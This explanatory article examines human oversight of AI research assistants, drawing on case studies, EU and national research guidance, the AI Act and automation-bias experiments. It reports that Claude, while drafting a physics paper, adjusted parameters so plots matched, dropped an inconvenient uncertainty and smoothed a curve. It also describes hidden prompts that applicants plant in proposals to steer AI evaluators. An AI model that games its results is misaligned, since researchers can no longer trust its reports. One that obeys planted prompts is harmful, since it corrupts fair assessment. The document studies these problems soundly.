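# Human oversight of AI research assistants: what it means in practice and whether it preserves quality

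## What it means to oversee an AI research assistant

An AI research assistant is an AI system that a researcher uses for part of a research project, from explaining a method to carrying out a whole statistical analysis. Most current assistants run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. A research agent is an assistant that plans and carries out many steps on its own, using tools such as code and search. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) makes much the same distinction between assistants that work "under close human direction" and systems that run multi-step workflows.

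Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person can inspect, correct or stop the AI's work before anyone uses it. Research institutions commonly ask for some form of it. The term doesn't specify how much the person checks, so it covers both a physicist who rederives every equation and a laboratory head who skims the finished manuscript.

### What the assistants do

Scientists now use AI at every stage of a project. In a survey of more than 600 scientists for Google, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (*AI in Science*, 2026) found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. The mix of tasks depends on the product. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (*Science at the Frontier*, 2026) report that among 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT research plan, reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Data analysis has a larger share in the 207,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's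 *How scientists use Claude* (2026). It accounts for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

Assistants also help choose what to study. In about 23% of the idea-related messages in OpenAI's sample, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose research questions, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study. More often, the scientist brought a question or a half-formed idea and wanted help with it.

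In January 2026 Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, released a paper that Claude Code had produced in under an hour with very little supervision. It extended a 2020 study Hall co-wrote on whether mailing a ballot to every voter helps one party or raises turnout. Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then redid the extension by hand, and *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) compares the two versions.

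- **Question.** Hall supplied it: does the old finding hold once the elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024 come in? He gave Claude the old paper and its replication files and asked for a plan, as he recalls in Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science*.
- **Literature.** Claude Code summarised the original paper accurately, used the eight works that the prompt listed and added one. All of them exist.
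- **Design.** It kept the old method, which compares counties before and after they adopt universal mail voting. It also kept the old way of dating adoption in California, by when a county joined a scheme called the Voter's Choice Act. But California has sent every voter a ballot since 2020, so on a plain reading all its counties had universal mail voting from that year.
- **Data.** It got the first election under the scheme right for 29 of 30 California counties, and the people had at first made the same mistake on the thirtieth. It missed the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington.
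- **Analysis.** It reproduced the published estimates exactly. On the new data it put the Democratic gain from mail voting at 0.3 percentage points, where Straus got 0.4. It skipped a comparison of periods that the prompt had requested, and it added new analyses that Straus and Hall thought poor.
- **Writing.** The draft cited few works and described one sample of counties while the code used another.

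Most of this is good work, and Straus and Hall call the extension remarkable, but California is a problem. When Straus dated adoption from when every voter got a ballot, the estimate rose from 0.4 to 0.9 points, a bigger change than Claude's data errors had caused. Someone had to ask what "universal mail voting" now means in California to find this, because rerunning the code would not have revealed it.

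This kind of checking is slow, and there is more and more to check. In *No. 032*, Torres (2026) describes a project in which thousands of agents, each with one piece of a brain dataset, finished in minutes what its authors estimate would take people months. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their backlog of untested hypotheses is growing and that demand for verification is substantial. In OpenAI's data, scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. That figure excludes any checking they did outside the chat, but 智东西 notes that nearly half of the scientists surveyed had trouble checking the output.

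### Four forms of oversight

Arrangements for oversight differ in when the person acts and in what the person can see at that moment.

| Form | When the person acts | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Working alongside | At any point during the work | Each step as it comes, including code and intermediate results |
| Approval gates | At fixed points that the AI cannot pass until a person decides | The plan, or the output of the phase just finished |
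| Final sign-off | Once, when the work is complete | The finished product |
| Later audit of logs | After the work is done, sometimes after publication | The record of steps, with whatever code and data survive |

Working alongside the assistant gives the overseer the closest view and takes the most effort. *Vibe physics* describes how Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, guided an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, through an entire particle-physics paper using only text prompts. The plan had 102 tasks, and the paper went through more than 110 drafts in two weeks; he estimates that such a paper usually takes a year. An early draft looked professional, but when he read it closely he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match. In a later plot, Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty because it was too large, then smoothed the curve. It had also copied the formula underlying the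 whole paper from a different physical system without modifying it, and Schwartz needed hours to establish that the formula was wrong. He had chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so this is close to a best case for the overseer.

Approval gates limit the attention required of the expert. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, built three of them into an automated workflow for social science. The known weakness is that people may approve automatically, without thinking. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles for the user of an AI agent, and for the "approver" role they list how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open problem.

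Final sign-off takes the least effort of any form of oversight and is the usual one for fully automated systems. In the position paper *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 representative systems by the main channel through which people give feedback. In seven of them, people judge only the finished output. Four have checkpoints between phases, four let people shape the plan, and four allow interruption at any time. The paper calls review at the end of the process inadequate for catching fabrications and bias. It recommends checks at several levels of detail, including audits of logs and code, provided that people can keep up with the volume.

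Emami and colleagues tested whether an agent would ask for help at the right moment, using a small model, GPT-5-mini, on ten research tasks. The agent asked no questions by default, and one when the researchers gave it a tool for asking and encouraged its use. When they required it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its score fell from 0.39 to 0.24. However, no person answered the questions, and an automatic message told the agent to carry on. The drop therefore shows the effect of asking without getting an answer, but not what effect knowledgeable replies would have had.

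An audit can examine earlier stages of the work than sign-off does, if the record is detailed enough. Straus's check of the vote-by-mail paper was a demanding audit because he collected the election data again. Claude's notes on its data decisions were too thin, which Straus and Hall attributed partly to a prompt that may not have been specific enough about record-keeping. An audit after publication is also too late to stop an error from reaching readers.

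### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

A person who has the chance to catch an AI's error may still miss it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence, or without looking for any. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice, as an author would by copying Claude's wrong date for Imperial County into the final dataset. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as an author would by overlooking the missing governors' races when no warning appeared. Experiments have produced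 both kinds, including a test of software alerts reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Both terms describe what happened to the output, regardless of the person's reasons. Automation bias can cause over-reliance, but so can lack of time or the difficulty of the task. Schwartz was looking hard for mistakes and still accepted the wrong central formula at first because it looked natural. Under-reliance gets less attention in debates about research integrity, but it wastes sound work and has its own causes. For example, people who overrate their own skill tend to rely on AI too little, according to research reviewed in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026).

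### Three comparisons

Whether oversight "preserves quality" depends on whether the supervised work is compared with what people would have produced alone or with what the AI would have produced alone. A full test therefore measures the quality of all three.

Whether people working with AI appear to do better or worse depends on what they are compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a medium-sized gain, but did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two performed better alone. Only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this literature cannot show whether the human contribution helped or hurt. The gain over people alone was larger where the AI was the stronger partner. Pairs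 did better on both comparisons where people and AI divided the work, though this is a correlation across very different experiments. The results vary so widely that the averages may not apply to work on a physics paper.

An invented example shows how a reviewer's contribution can differ from the quality of the work. Suppose an assistant produces 100 results, 20 of them flawed. The reviewer finds 60% of the flawed results (her catch rate) and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, so she removes 12 flawed results and 4 sound ones. Of the 84 results she accepts, 8 (9.5%) are flawed.

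A year later the assistant is better, and only 5 results in 100 are flawed. The reviewer's catch rate has fallen to 20%, perhaps because the remaining flaws are subtler or because she has stopped looking so hard. She now finds one flawed result and still rejects 5% of the sound ones. Four flawed results remain among the roughly 94 she accepts, an error rate of about 4%, which is less than half the rate a year earlier. But the AI alone would have had an error rate of 5%, and she now discards nearly five sound results for each flawed one she finds. A university that tracked only the final error rate would wrongly conclude that its oversight was working better than ever.

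In general, if *f* is the share of results that are flawed, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of sound results wrongly rejected, then the flawed share of what gets through is

*f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)].

Review lowers the error rate only when *c* is greater than *r*. When the two are equal, review is no better than rejecting results at random. The formula also doesn't include the error rate of people working alone. If 7 in 100 of their results would have been flawed, the supervised assistant did worse than they would have in the first year and better in the second.

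### Is a responsible person a safeguard?

Many demands for a human in the loop rest on the belief that a person who knows the field and must answer for errors will look for them. Schwartz states in his paper's acknowledgements that he is "fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity" of it, and he checked the work accordingly. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) support human control for a different reason in *AI for Auto-Research*, which reviews work through June 2026. They find AI strongest on structured tasks with outside checks and much weaker at judging novelty and scientific worth, and they conclude that collaboration under human governance is the most credible way to use it.

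Ding and colleagues also want to keep people involved, but they do not accept that a person's presence means a result has been verified. Their August 2026 survey describes what they call the verification gap, in which agents can finish research tasks more readily than anyone can check the resulting claims. Of the 24 systems they examined, 20 release their code, but only nine release the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. Twenty-one disclose at least one point where a person enters the process, but choosing the topic counts as such a point.

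Their argument about oversight starts from the premise that a claim deserves trust in proportion to the strength of the independent check behind it. When a person does the checking, that strength depends on their ability to tell good output from bad. A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" gives no evidence of this ability, so careful approval and rubber-stamping look the same afterwards. Human oversight is therefore another check whose error rate somebody has to measure. In one experiment that the survey describes, people guided a coding agent throughout. The agent never completed a full task when they looked only at its visible output, but letting them see the code restored progress. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a similar argument from medicine, that a clinician's presence is not enough without the knowledge, cognitive capacity, authority and opportunity to intervene.

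Catch rates are hard to measure in real research because nobody knows where the errors are. Measuring them requires planting errors or having someone redo the work, as Straus did, and both take a lot of work. Having a named author who takes responsibility is useful apart from catching errors, since readers need someone who will correct or retract a paper, but it gives no estimate of how many errors the author will find. Authors can both take responsibility and report how they checked the work. Vaccaro and colleagues take full responsibility for their meta-analysis, which AI agents largely carried out, and also report checking samples of 30 papers at each of three stages. They describe this as a sanity check, not a formal reliability study.

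If oversight works mainly because someone takes responsibility, competent people who sign their names should catch most serious errors under any of the four forms of oversight. If Ding and colleagues are right, the share of errors caught will vary widely with what the reviewer can see and how much time she has, and readers will learn little about either from her signature.

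## What the European Commission, universities and funders require

Official rules make clear who is responsible for an AI's errors, but they give researchers much less help finding them. The most definite rules bar AI from a task or limit how much work one person may submit. The European Commission's guidelines are the main example in this section because the Commission wrote them for every discipline and has revised them three times since 2024.

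### The Commission's living guidelines

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are non-binding advice for researchers, research organisations and funders. They come from the European Research Area Forum, where the Commission meets national governments and research bodies. Any law or funder's requirement takes precedence over the guidelines.

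The first version of the guidance dates from March 2024. Many universities were already writing their own rules, and the European Commission (2024) explained that the Forum wanted guidance that could make rules more consistent across countries and organisations. The second version, of April 2025, gave researchers six duties and warned that AI models invent citations.

By May 2026 the Commission also warned that a model can cite a real paper but summarise it wrongly, so the third version of its guidelines made researchers responsible for checking "all the references and content of the citations and the summaries". It also added advice about other people's AI tools, such as software that takes notes in a confidential meeting. The Commission became less prescriptive about disclosure, meaning a published statement of how AI was used. In 2025 the main text suggested giving the tool's name, version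 and date and describing how it affected the research. The May 2026 revision moved that suggestion to a footnote and told researchers in the main text to follow their journal or discipline. A notice on an Austrian research portal, *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026), describes the revision as "limited and technical".

In its announcement, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), the Commission calls the October 2026 version the most comprehensive update since the first. It has a new structure, guidance on research agents, and more detail on using AI in peer review and in judging funding proposals.

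The headline principles are different too. The versions of 2025 and May 2026 used four principles from the European code of conduct for research integrity: reliability, honesty, respect and accountability. Reliability included "verifying and reproducing the information produced by the AI". The four points that open the October version are these:

- Researchers should always consider whether AI is the right and best tool for the task.
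- Accountability stays with the researchers and with the institutions they belong to.
- Confidentiality is non-negotiable.
- Transparency and disclosure are necessary for trust.

The Commission still bases the guidelines on the older principles and says that AI does not change them. But the four headline points no longer include verification, so a reader who remembers only those will know who is responsible for a wrong result but won't have been told to check for errors. Naming institutions alongside researchers is an improvement, since universities decide how much time and training their staff have for checking.

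### What the October version says about research agents

The Commission uses the OECD's definition of AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools to reach goals and adapt as circumstances change. It gives coding as an example, and cites recently solved mathematical problems as a sign that AI could become "a fundamental partner or tool in the research process". It adds in the announcement that greater autonomy makes oversight, accountability and reliability more important.

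That is right, but the old principles are hard to apply to agents. A researcher who asks a chatbot to explain a statistical test reads the whole answer, but one who has an agent clean data, choose a model and draft the results sees only a small part of what it did. The brain-data project that Torres describes used thousands of agents at once. The researcher is still accountable for every step but can't check them all, so somebody has to decide which ones she will check.

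The Commission touched on this difficulty in a footnote to the May version, which draws on earlier ethics guidelines by an expert group that the EU set up. The footnote distinguishes three arrangements:

| Term | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Intervenes in every decision cycle of the system |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervenes while the system is being designed, then monitors how it runs |
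| Human-in-command | Oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects, and decides when and how to use it |

The Commission's footnote uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean human intervention in every decision cycle, which it describes as "in many cases neither possible nor desirable". Research policy usually uses the term much more broadly. A university that promises a human in the loop could mean either, and in the narrow sense it would be promising something the Commission considers often impractical.

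### Duties of researchers, organisations and funders

The details below come from the May text, and the October revision of the recommendations changed some of the wording. The first duty is the same in both versions. Researchers are ultimately responsible for scientific output, including anything an AI produced.

Under the May text, researchers also had to be open about substantial use of AI, protect confidential and personal data, respect copyright and privacy law, keep learning how to use the tools, and refrain from substantial use in activities that affect other researchers, such as peer review. Basic editorial help didn't count as substantial, but interpreting a data analysis, reviewing literature, identifying research gaps and developing hypotheses could. By this test, Hall's use of Claude Code to extend the study of voting by mail was clearly substantial, while an author who had an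 assistant correct her English didn't need to declare it.

The rules were stricter for people judging others' work. A peer reviewer could use AI to look up background or clarify a particular concept. Using it to understand a paper's main elements or to draft the report counted as substantial use.

Research organisations had to train staff at every career stage, and the Commission listed verifying output among the subjects. They also had to keep track of how staff used AI, consult staff about policy and, where possible and necessary, run AI tools under their own control so that researchers could use them with unpublished data. Of these duties, training in verification bears most directly on how many errors people catch, but the Commission let the organisations decide what that training would contain.

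Funders had to ask applicants to declare substantial use of AI in preparing a proposal and to explain what part AI would play in the research itself. Funders could use AI in their own administration but not to assess the scientific content of projects. They also had to guard against hidden prompts, which are instructions that an applicant plants in a document, perhaps in invisible text, to steer any AI that processes it towards a favourable verdict. A person reading the proposal would never see them, so careful reading does not reduce this risk. The Commission wanted funders to prohibit the practice and build safeguards into their IT systems.

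Disclosure is a duty, but the Commission cited evidence that admitting to AI help with writing may lower the score that assessors give. It told organisations and funders to make disclosure safe, which may be hard because an assessor who marks a proposal down after reading the declaration need not say why. As long as applicants expect a penalty for honesty, their declarations will understate how much they use AI.

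### What British institutions tell their researchers

The Commission expects institutions to adapt its advice, so what they publish matters. *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (Uttley, 2026), written for the UK Committee on Research Integrity, covers 44 higher education institutions and 23 research organisations, including funders, academies and learned societies. Uttley searched the open internet for policies, strategies and guidance as they stood in September 2025. She left out anything behind a staff login, so some institutions may have had internal rules that she did not count.

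At 27 of the 44 universities (61%), the guidance concentrated on teaching and assessment. Twelve (27%) had a policy or guidance specifically for research. Six (14%) went beyond what is allowed and forbidden and gave detailed guidance to build researchers' skills. Only one university combined a position statement, a strategy, a policy and detailed guidance. The research organisations had done more. Of the 23, 18 had a strategy, a policy or at least a think piece on AI in research.

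Uttley found broad agreement on the principles that people remain accountable for errors, AI systems cannot be authors, researchers must declare substantive use, and reviewers must not use AI in confidential peer review. Institutions also broadly distrusted software meant to detect AI-written text, partly because it may wrongly flag non-native English speakers, and many banned it.

The policies disagreed on the details. Some required a record of tools, prompts and outputs, while others accepted a brief acknowledgement. Some limited "substantial use" to interpretation and analysis, while others required a declaration for any AI-assisted content beyond basic proofreading. A researcher who moved between two such universities could breach the second one's policy by doing the same work that had complied with the first's. Institutions also disagreed about how to cite a chatbot. Some suggested treating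 its answers like personal correspondence, which readers cannot retrieve, and others wanted the chatbot mentioned only in the acknowledgements.

Uttley found little or nothing about what AI might do to entry-level research jobs, fair access to training for technical and professional staff, or the working conditions of people who label training data. Examples came more often from science and engineering than from the arts and humanities, although social scientists have their own problems, such as AI transcripts that lose some of the cultural meaning of an interview.

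Uttley reports that the guidance stressed critical evaluation of AI output, including verification techniques and audit trails, but she does not say how many policies explain how to do it. The closest estimate is the six universities with detailed guidance on skills, which is imperfect because a course on writing good prompts would also count as building skills. The review shows that British institutions agree that someone should check AI output, but Uttley lists how much researchers do so, and by what methods, among the questions for future research.

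Uttley also warns that verification and oversight may become a new form of hidden labour. If a doctoral student spends three days checking an agent's dataset and the published paper mentions neither the student nor the three days, the head of the group will think oversight takes little work.

### Rules for applicants and evaluators

Funders need rules that thousands of people can follow, and some of their rules are much more specific. The clearest example is *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, which the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, issued in March 2026 for the experts who judge its proposals. Its two principles are that reviewers may not delegate the evaluation and may not break confidentiality.

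In the ERC's examples, a reviewer may not upload a proposal to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because that discloses it to a third party. Running a model on her own computer solves the confidentiality problem, but she still may not ask it for a summary to save time, since understanding the whole proposal is a core part of her job. She also may not ask it whether the project is novel. She may have an AI polish the language of her report if she gives it no part of the proposal and doesn't ask it for arguments. If she has written her main points as bullets, she may use a secure local tool to expand them into paragraphs as long as it adds no new judgements, though the ERC prefers the bullets.

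The ERC's ban is clear enough for reviewers to know what they may do, but others would have trouble checking whether they complied. A reviewer who read an AI summary instead of the proposal could still submit a plausible report. The ERC bases the ban on the principle that forming a judgement is a human responsibility, not on evidence that AI judges proposals badly. If reviewers obey the rule, it guarantees a human evaluation, but that evaluation may not be better than one made with AI help.

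The ERC's permission to expand bullet points also seems to conflict with the Commission's May guidelines, which classed drafting a peer review report as a substantial use to avoid. Turning finished judgements into sentences may not count as drafting, but reasonable reviewers could disagree about that.

The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign researchers to Germany, places almost no restrictions on applicants' use of AI. The Humboldt Foundation (2025) welcomes AI as an aid, does not require applicants to disclose its use, and considers trying to detect AI-written text neither useful nor feasible. It assesses the applicant's own contribution in other ways. Reviewers judge originality, the committee considers career history and publications, and the proposed host describes how they came into contact with the applicant and the project. A host's account of several months of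 discussion is better evidence of who had the idea than a declaration of AI use would be.

The Foundation had tested AI systems and concluded that they could not independently write a convincing proposal. That was a reasonable basis for its policy in December 2025, but the finding is about the models of that time, and a policy that depends on it needs a new test whenever models improve substantially.

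CoNRS section 2's *Note on the use of generative AI models* (2026) comes from one of the committees that assess researchers and job candidates for the CNRS, France's national research organisation. The committee refers to recent results in mathematics and computer science and admits that scientists have no consensus yet on good use. It holds authors fully responsible for the whole of a document, including citing and attributing the results and ideas it uses. This standard is hard to meet when a model presents an idea without its source.

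CoNRS section 2 also covers a kind of misconduct that AI makes easier. Suppose a mathematician hears that a colleague is two months into a problem, and gives the problem to an AI that evening. The committee says that deliberately working on colleagues' ideas or unpublished leads in this way, without seeking to collaborate, must be prohibited. Checking for errors would not address this, since the resulting proof might be correct.

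American funders have used both disclosure and limits. In December 2023 the National Science Foundation encouraged applicants to state whether and how they had used generative AI to develop a proposal, and it barred reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools that it had not approved. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, went further in July 2025. In a notice called *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, it said it would not regard applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas, and it limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. The limit is easier to enforce because the agency only has to count applications, whereas the rule on AI use requires someone to establish how a text was produced.

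### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and Article 14 deals with human oversight in more detail than most research guidance. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for selecting job applicants, deciding on university admission and marking students' work, as well as AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The maker must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

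- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These conditions are sensible and close to those for clinicians in the argument from medicine.

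On automation bias, though, the law requires only awareness. A reviewer can know about the bias and still follow a wrong recommendation, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often that happens. It prescribes a definite check in only one case. When a system identifies a person remotely from a face or another biometric feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The rule does not specify how well they must check.

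Article 14 seldom applies to AI research assistants. The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development work on AI systems before they reach the market, except testing in real-world conditions. ChatGPT and Claude were not made solely for research, so the first exemption does not cover them. But Article 14 covers only high-risk uses, and helping with a literature search or a regression is not on the list of those uses. A university could therefore have to meet Article 14 for software that ranks laboratory job applicants, but not for the agent that analyses the laboratory's data.

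The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and education, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates make little difference for most AI research assistants, because the rules would not cover them.

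### Applying the rules to the vote-by-mail paper

Suppose a political scientist had received Claude Code's paper on voting by mail and followed the Commission's May guidelines exactly. She would have named the tool in her methods section, accepted responsibility for the result, and checked the references and the summary of the original study, which were both sound. The Commission also stressed cross-validation, meaning checks against other methods or data, for automated data analysis. If she had taken that to mean comparing the dataset with official election results, she would have found the missing races in Utah and Washington.

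She could have done all this and still missed the most consequential problem, Claude's outdated rule for when California's counties adopted universal mail voting. She had to know about California or ask what the variable was supposed to measure to notice it. She would have been responsible for the mistake under the guidelines, even though following them would not have led her to it.

The best defence of broad principles is that the Commission cannot fairly be expected to cover specifics such as Californian election law. A mathematician checks a proof line by line, a historian goes back to the archive and a chemist repeats the reaction, so a single procedure would be either too vague to be useful or wrong for most disciplines. The Commission asks institutions to adapt its advice to their disciplines and keep it proportionate, and Uttley likewise favours "non-prescriptive frameworks built on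 high-level principles" with regular review. Technology also changes quickly. The Commission has needed four versions of its advice in 31 months, and a detailed checklist for the chatbots of March 2024 would have been little use for supervising agents.

The Commission can reasonably say that the details belong to departments, but this works only if universities or their departments write the procedures. A department can't justify leaving out the details by pointing back to the Commission's principles. In Uttley's sample, only about a quarter of the universities had any guidance specific to research, let alone to one discipline.

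Some procedures do not age quickly. Reading the whole proposal, opening every cited paper, and having a second person rebuild a sample of the data are as useful with this year's models as with those of 2024. A politics department could also require a person to write down how the team will code each policy change, and check that coding rule against the current law, before any analysis runs. This approval gate takes perhaps an afternoon. It would have had a good chance of catching the California problem in the vote-by-mail paper, and later readers could ask to see the written rule.

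A useful test of any of these rules is whether an outsider can check compliance. The NIH can count applications. A journal can see whether a paper contains a disclosure, but not whether the disclosure is complete. The Commission asked researchers in May to "maintain a critical approach", but an outsider can't tell whether they did unless they keep a record of what they checked.

### Declining to use AI

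Most guidance is about how to use AI well, which can give the impression that everyone will use it, but the Commission's October guidelines also allow for not using it. Their first principle is to consider whether AI is the right tool, and they invite the whole scientific community to reflect critically on when AI is needed.

Researchers can sometimes comply only by not using generative AI. CoNRS section 2 forbids them to process confidential or sensitive data with any generative AI other than the one their employer provides. If a sociologist has recorded interviews about domestic violence and their institution provides no suitable tool, they have to process the recordings without one.

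In other cases, checking takes longer than doing the work without AI, as when a historian could translate a medieval charter herself faster than she could check an AI's translation. She may also come to know the charter less well by checking than by translating. The French committee raises the wider question of what environmental, human and financial cost is acceptable for the collective use of these tools. A researcher can't settle that question by checking the output, because the tools use electricity whether or not their answers are right.

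Relying on assistants may also erode the skill needed to oversee them. Schwartz could find the wrong formula in Claude's physics paper because he had chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself. People develop that ability by doing the work. If a generation of doctoral students hands its calculations to an assistant, fewer people may be able to supervise one later. This is still a worry rather than a finding, and Uttley lists possible harm to researchers' cognitive and analytical skills among the matters that still need study.

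The main argument against declining to use AI is that it can make the work worse. In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, and a researcher who refuses all AI output will sometimes miss help that would have improved her work. The Humboldt Foundation points out that text-generating tools particularly help people who have to write in English as a foreign language, so a norm against using them would disadvantage a chemist in Hanoi more than one in Boston. These are good reasons not to expect others to decline, but they don't oblige a researcher to use AI on a particular task, especially if she already does it well and has no practical way to check the output.

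Declining to use AI oneself is easier than keeping it out of a whole project. A co-author may have used an agent to clean the shared data, and a partner's software may be transcribing the weekly call. In May the Commission advised researchers to remember that third parties may be using such tools and to tell them about the risks. A researcher who wants a project to be free of AI therefore has to agree on this with her collaborators at the start.

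## Experiments on people who receive wrong advice from a machine

The AI Act calls for people who oversee an AI to remain aware of automation bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments on a related question, whether people copy fewer of an AI's mistakes after reading that it makes them. The warning worked well in one experiment but barely worked when they repeated that experiment.

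### Warnings about a biased AI

Participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined the diagnosis. After some practice, participants classified 60 samples, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI. Fifty labels were right, and the ten wrong ones were all on samples with one mix of colours, such as 60% dark and 40% light. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its mistake as a habit.

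The first experiment had 175 university students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment had 198 adults from an online recruitment platform. Half read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased, while the other half read only that AI advice can reduce human error. The third experiment, with 243 adults, repeated the second and added a group who read the warning but had no help from the AI.

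The table gives the share of mistakes on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. For the second experiment, it averages two subgroups, one that saw false alarms from the AI and one that saw missed cases.

| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Read "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Read nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
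| 2 | Warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warned, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the first experiment only weakly supports this. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group that read nothing, but only in the second half of the assisted phase. Results for the two wordings did not differ significantly. The general warning in the second experiment had a clearer effect, cutting errors by more than 40%.

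The third experiment is the most informative because it shows how people do alone. With the AI on, the error rate was 31 percentage points higher for unwarned people than for unassisted people, and 28 points higher for warned people, so the warning removed only about a tenth of the extra errors. After the AI was turned off, the gap was 18 points for unwarned people and 9 for warned people, so half of the acquired bias remained despite the warning. Even that halving is uncertain, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly at either stage. Vicente and Matute base their conclusion on the finding that, with the AI off, only the unwarned group still did significantly worse than people who had never had it.

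These participants knew that the AI could be wrong. More than 80% in both assisted groups said they had noticed errors, and their average guesses at the error rate, 20% and 19%, were close to the true 17%. But they still had to look at the cells to tell which labels were wrong.

Across all 60 samples in the third experiment, people using the AI got about 6% wrong, whether or not they had been warned. People working alone got about 3% wrong, and the AI alone got 17% wrong. The human overseers therefore removed most of the AI's errors, but people still made more errors with the AI than without it. A hospital that compared the supervised AI only with the unsupervised AI would have judged this oversight a success.

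The task was easy, though, and few researchers would keep using an assistant so much worse than they were. More often, the assistant is better than its user at much of the work.

### Clinicians, recruiters and fact-checkers

In a 2023 test of an image-recognition system, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with the AI and once without, two weeks apart. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 mistakes. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the same clinician had read the scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed those 132 mistakes to automation bias.

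The published results imply that the AI alone was right on about 91% of the scans, so the clinicians with AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. With AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 88% to 99% on the scans the AI got right and fell from 77% to 67% on those it got wrong. Overall, the gain far outweighed the loss because the AI was usually right.

The 45.5% figure is probably somewhat too high. In about 60 readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one even though the AI's advice was wrong. They evidently change their minds about hard scans when they read them again two weeks later, so some of the 132 changes for the worse may have had nothing to do with the AI.

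Expertise helped, but the AI still misled the nine specialists on an average of 1.6 scans each, compared with 4.5 for clinicians without training in sports medicine. The researchers had shown everyone examples of the AI's errors and told them not to rely on it when its stated confidence was low, yet the AI misled them most often in a low-confidence range. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them.

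People may also check less when the AI is better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested this in a field experiment that he wrote up in 2022, before ChatGPT was in common use. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some worked without AI, and the others used an AI that they knew was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate. Recruiters with the 75% version outperformed those with the 85% version, spent longer on each application and learned where the AI was weak.

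The invented example of the reviewer whose catch rate fell as her assistant improved follows the same pattern. Dell'Acqua does not conclude that employers should buy worse AI, and less checking can be sensible when the AI makes almost no mistakes. But when the AI was 85% accurate, the recruiters could still add a lot to its advice, and some of them stopped doing so.

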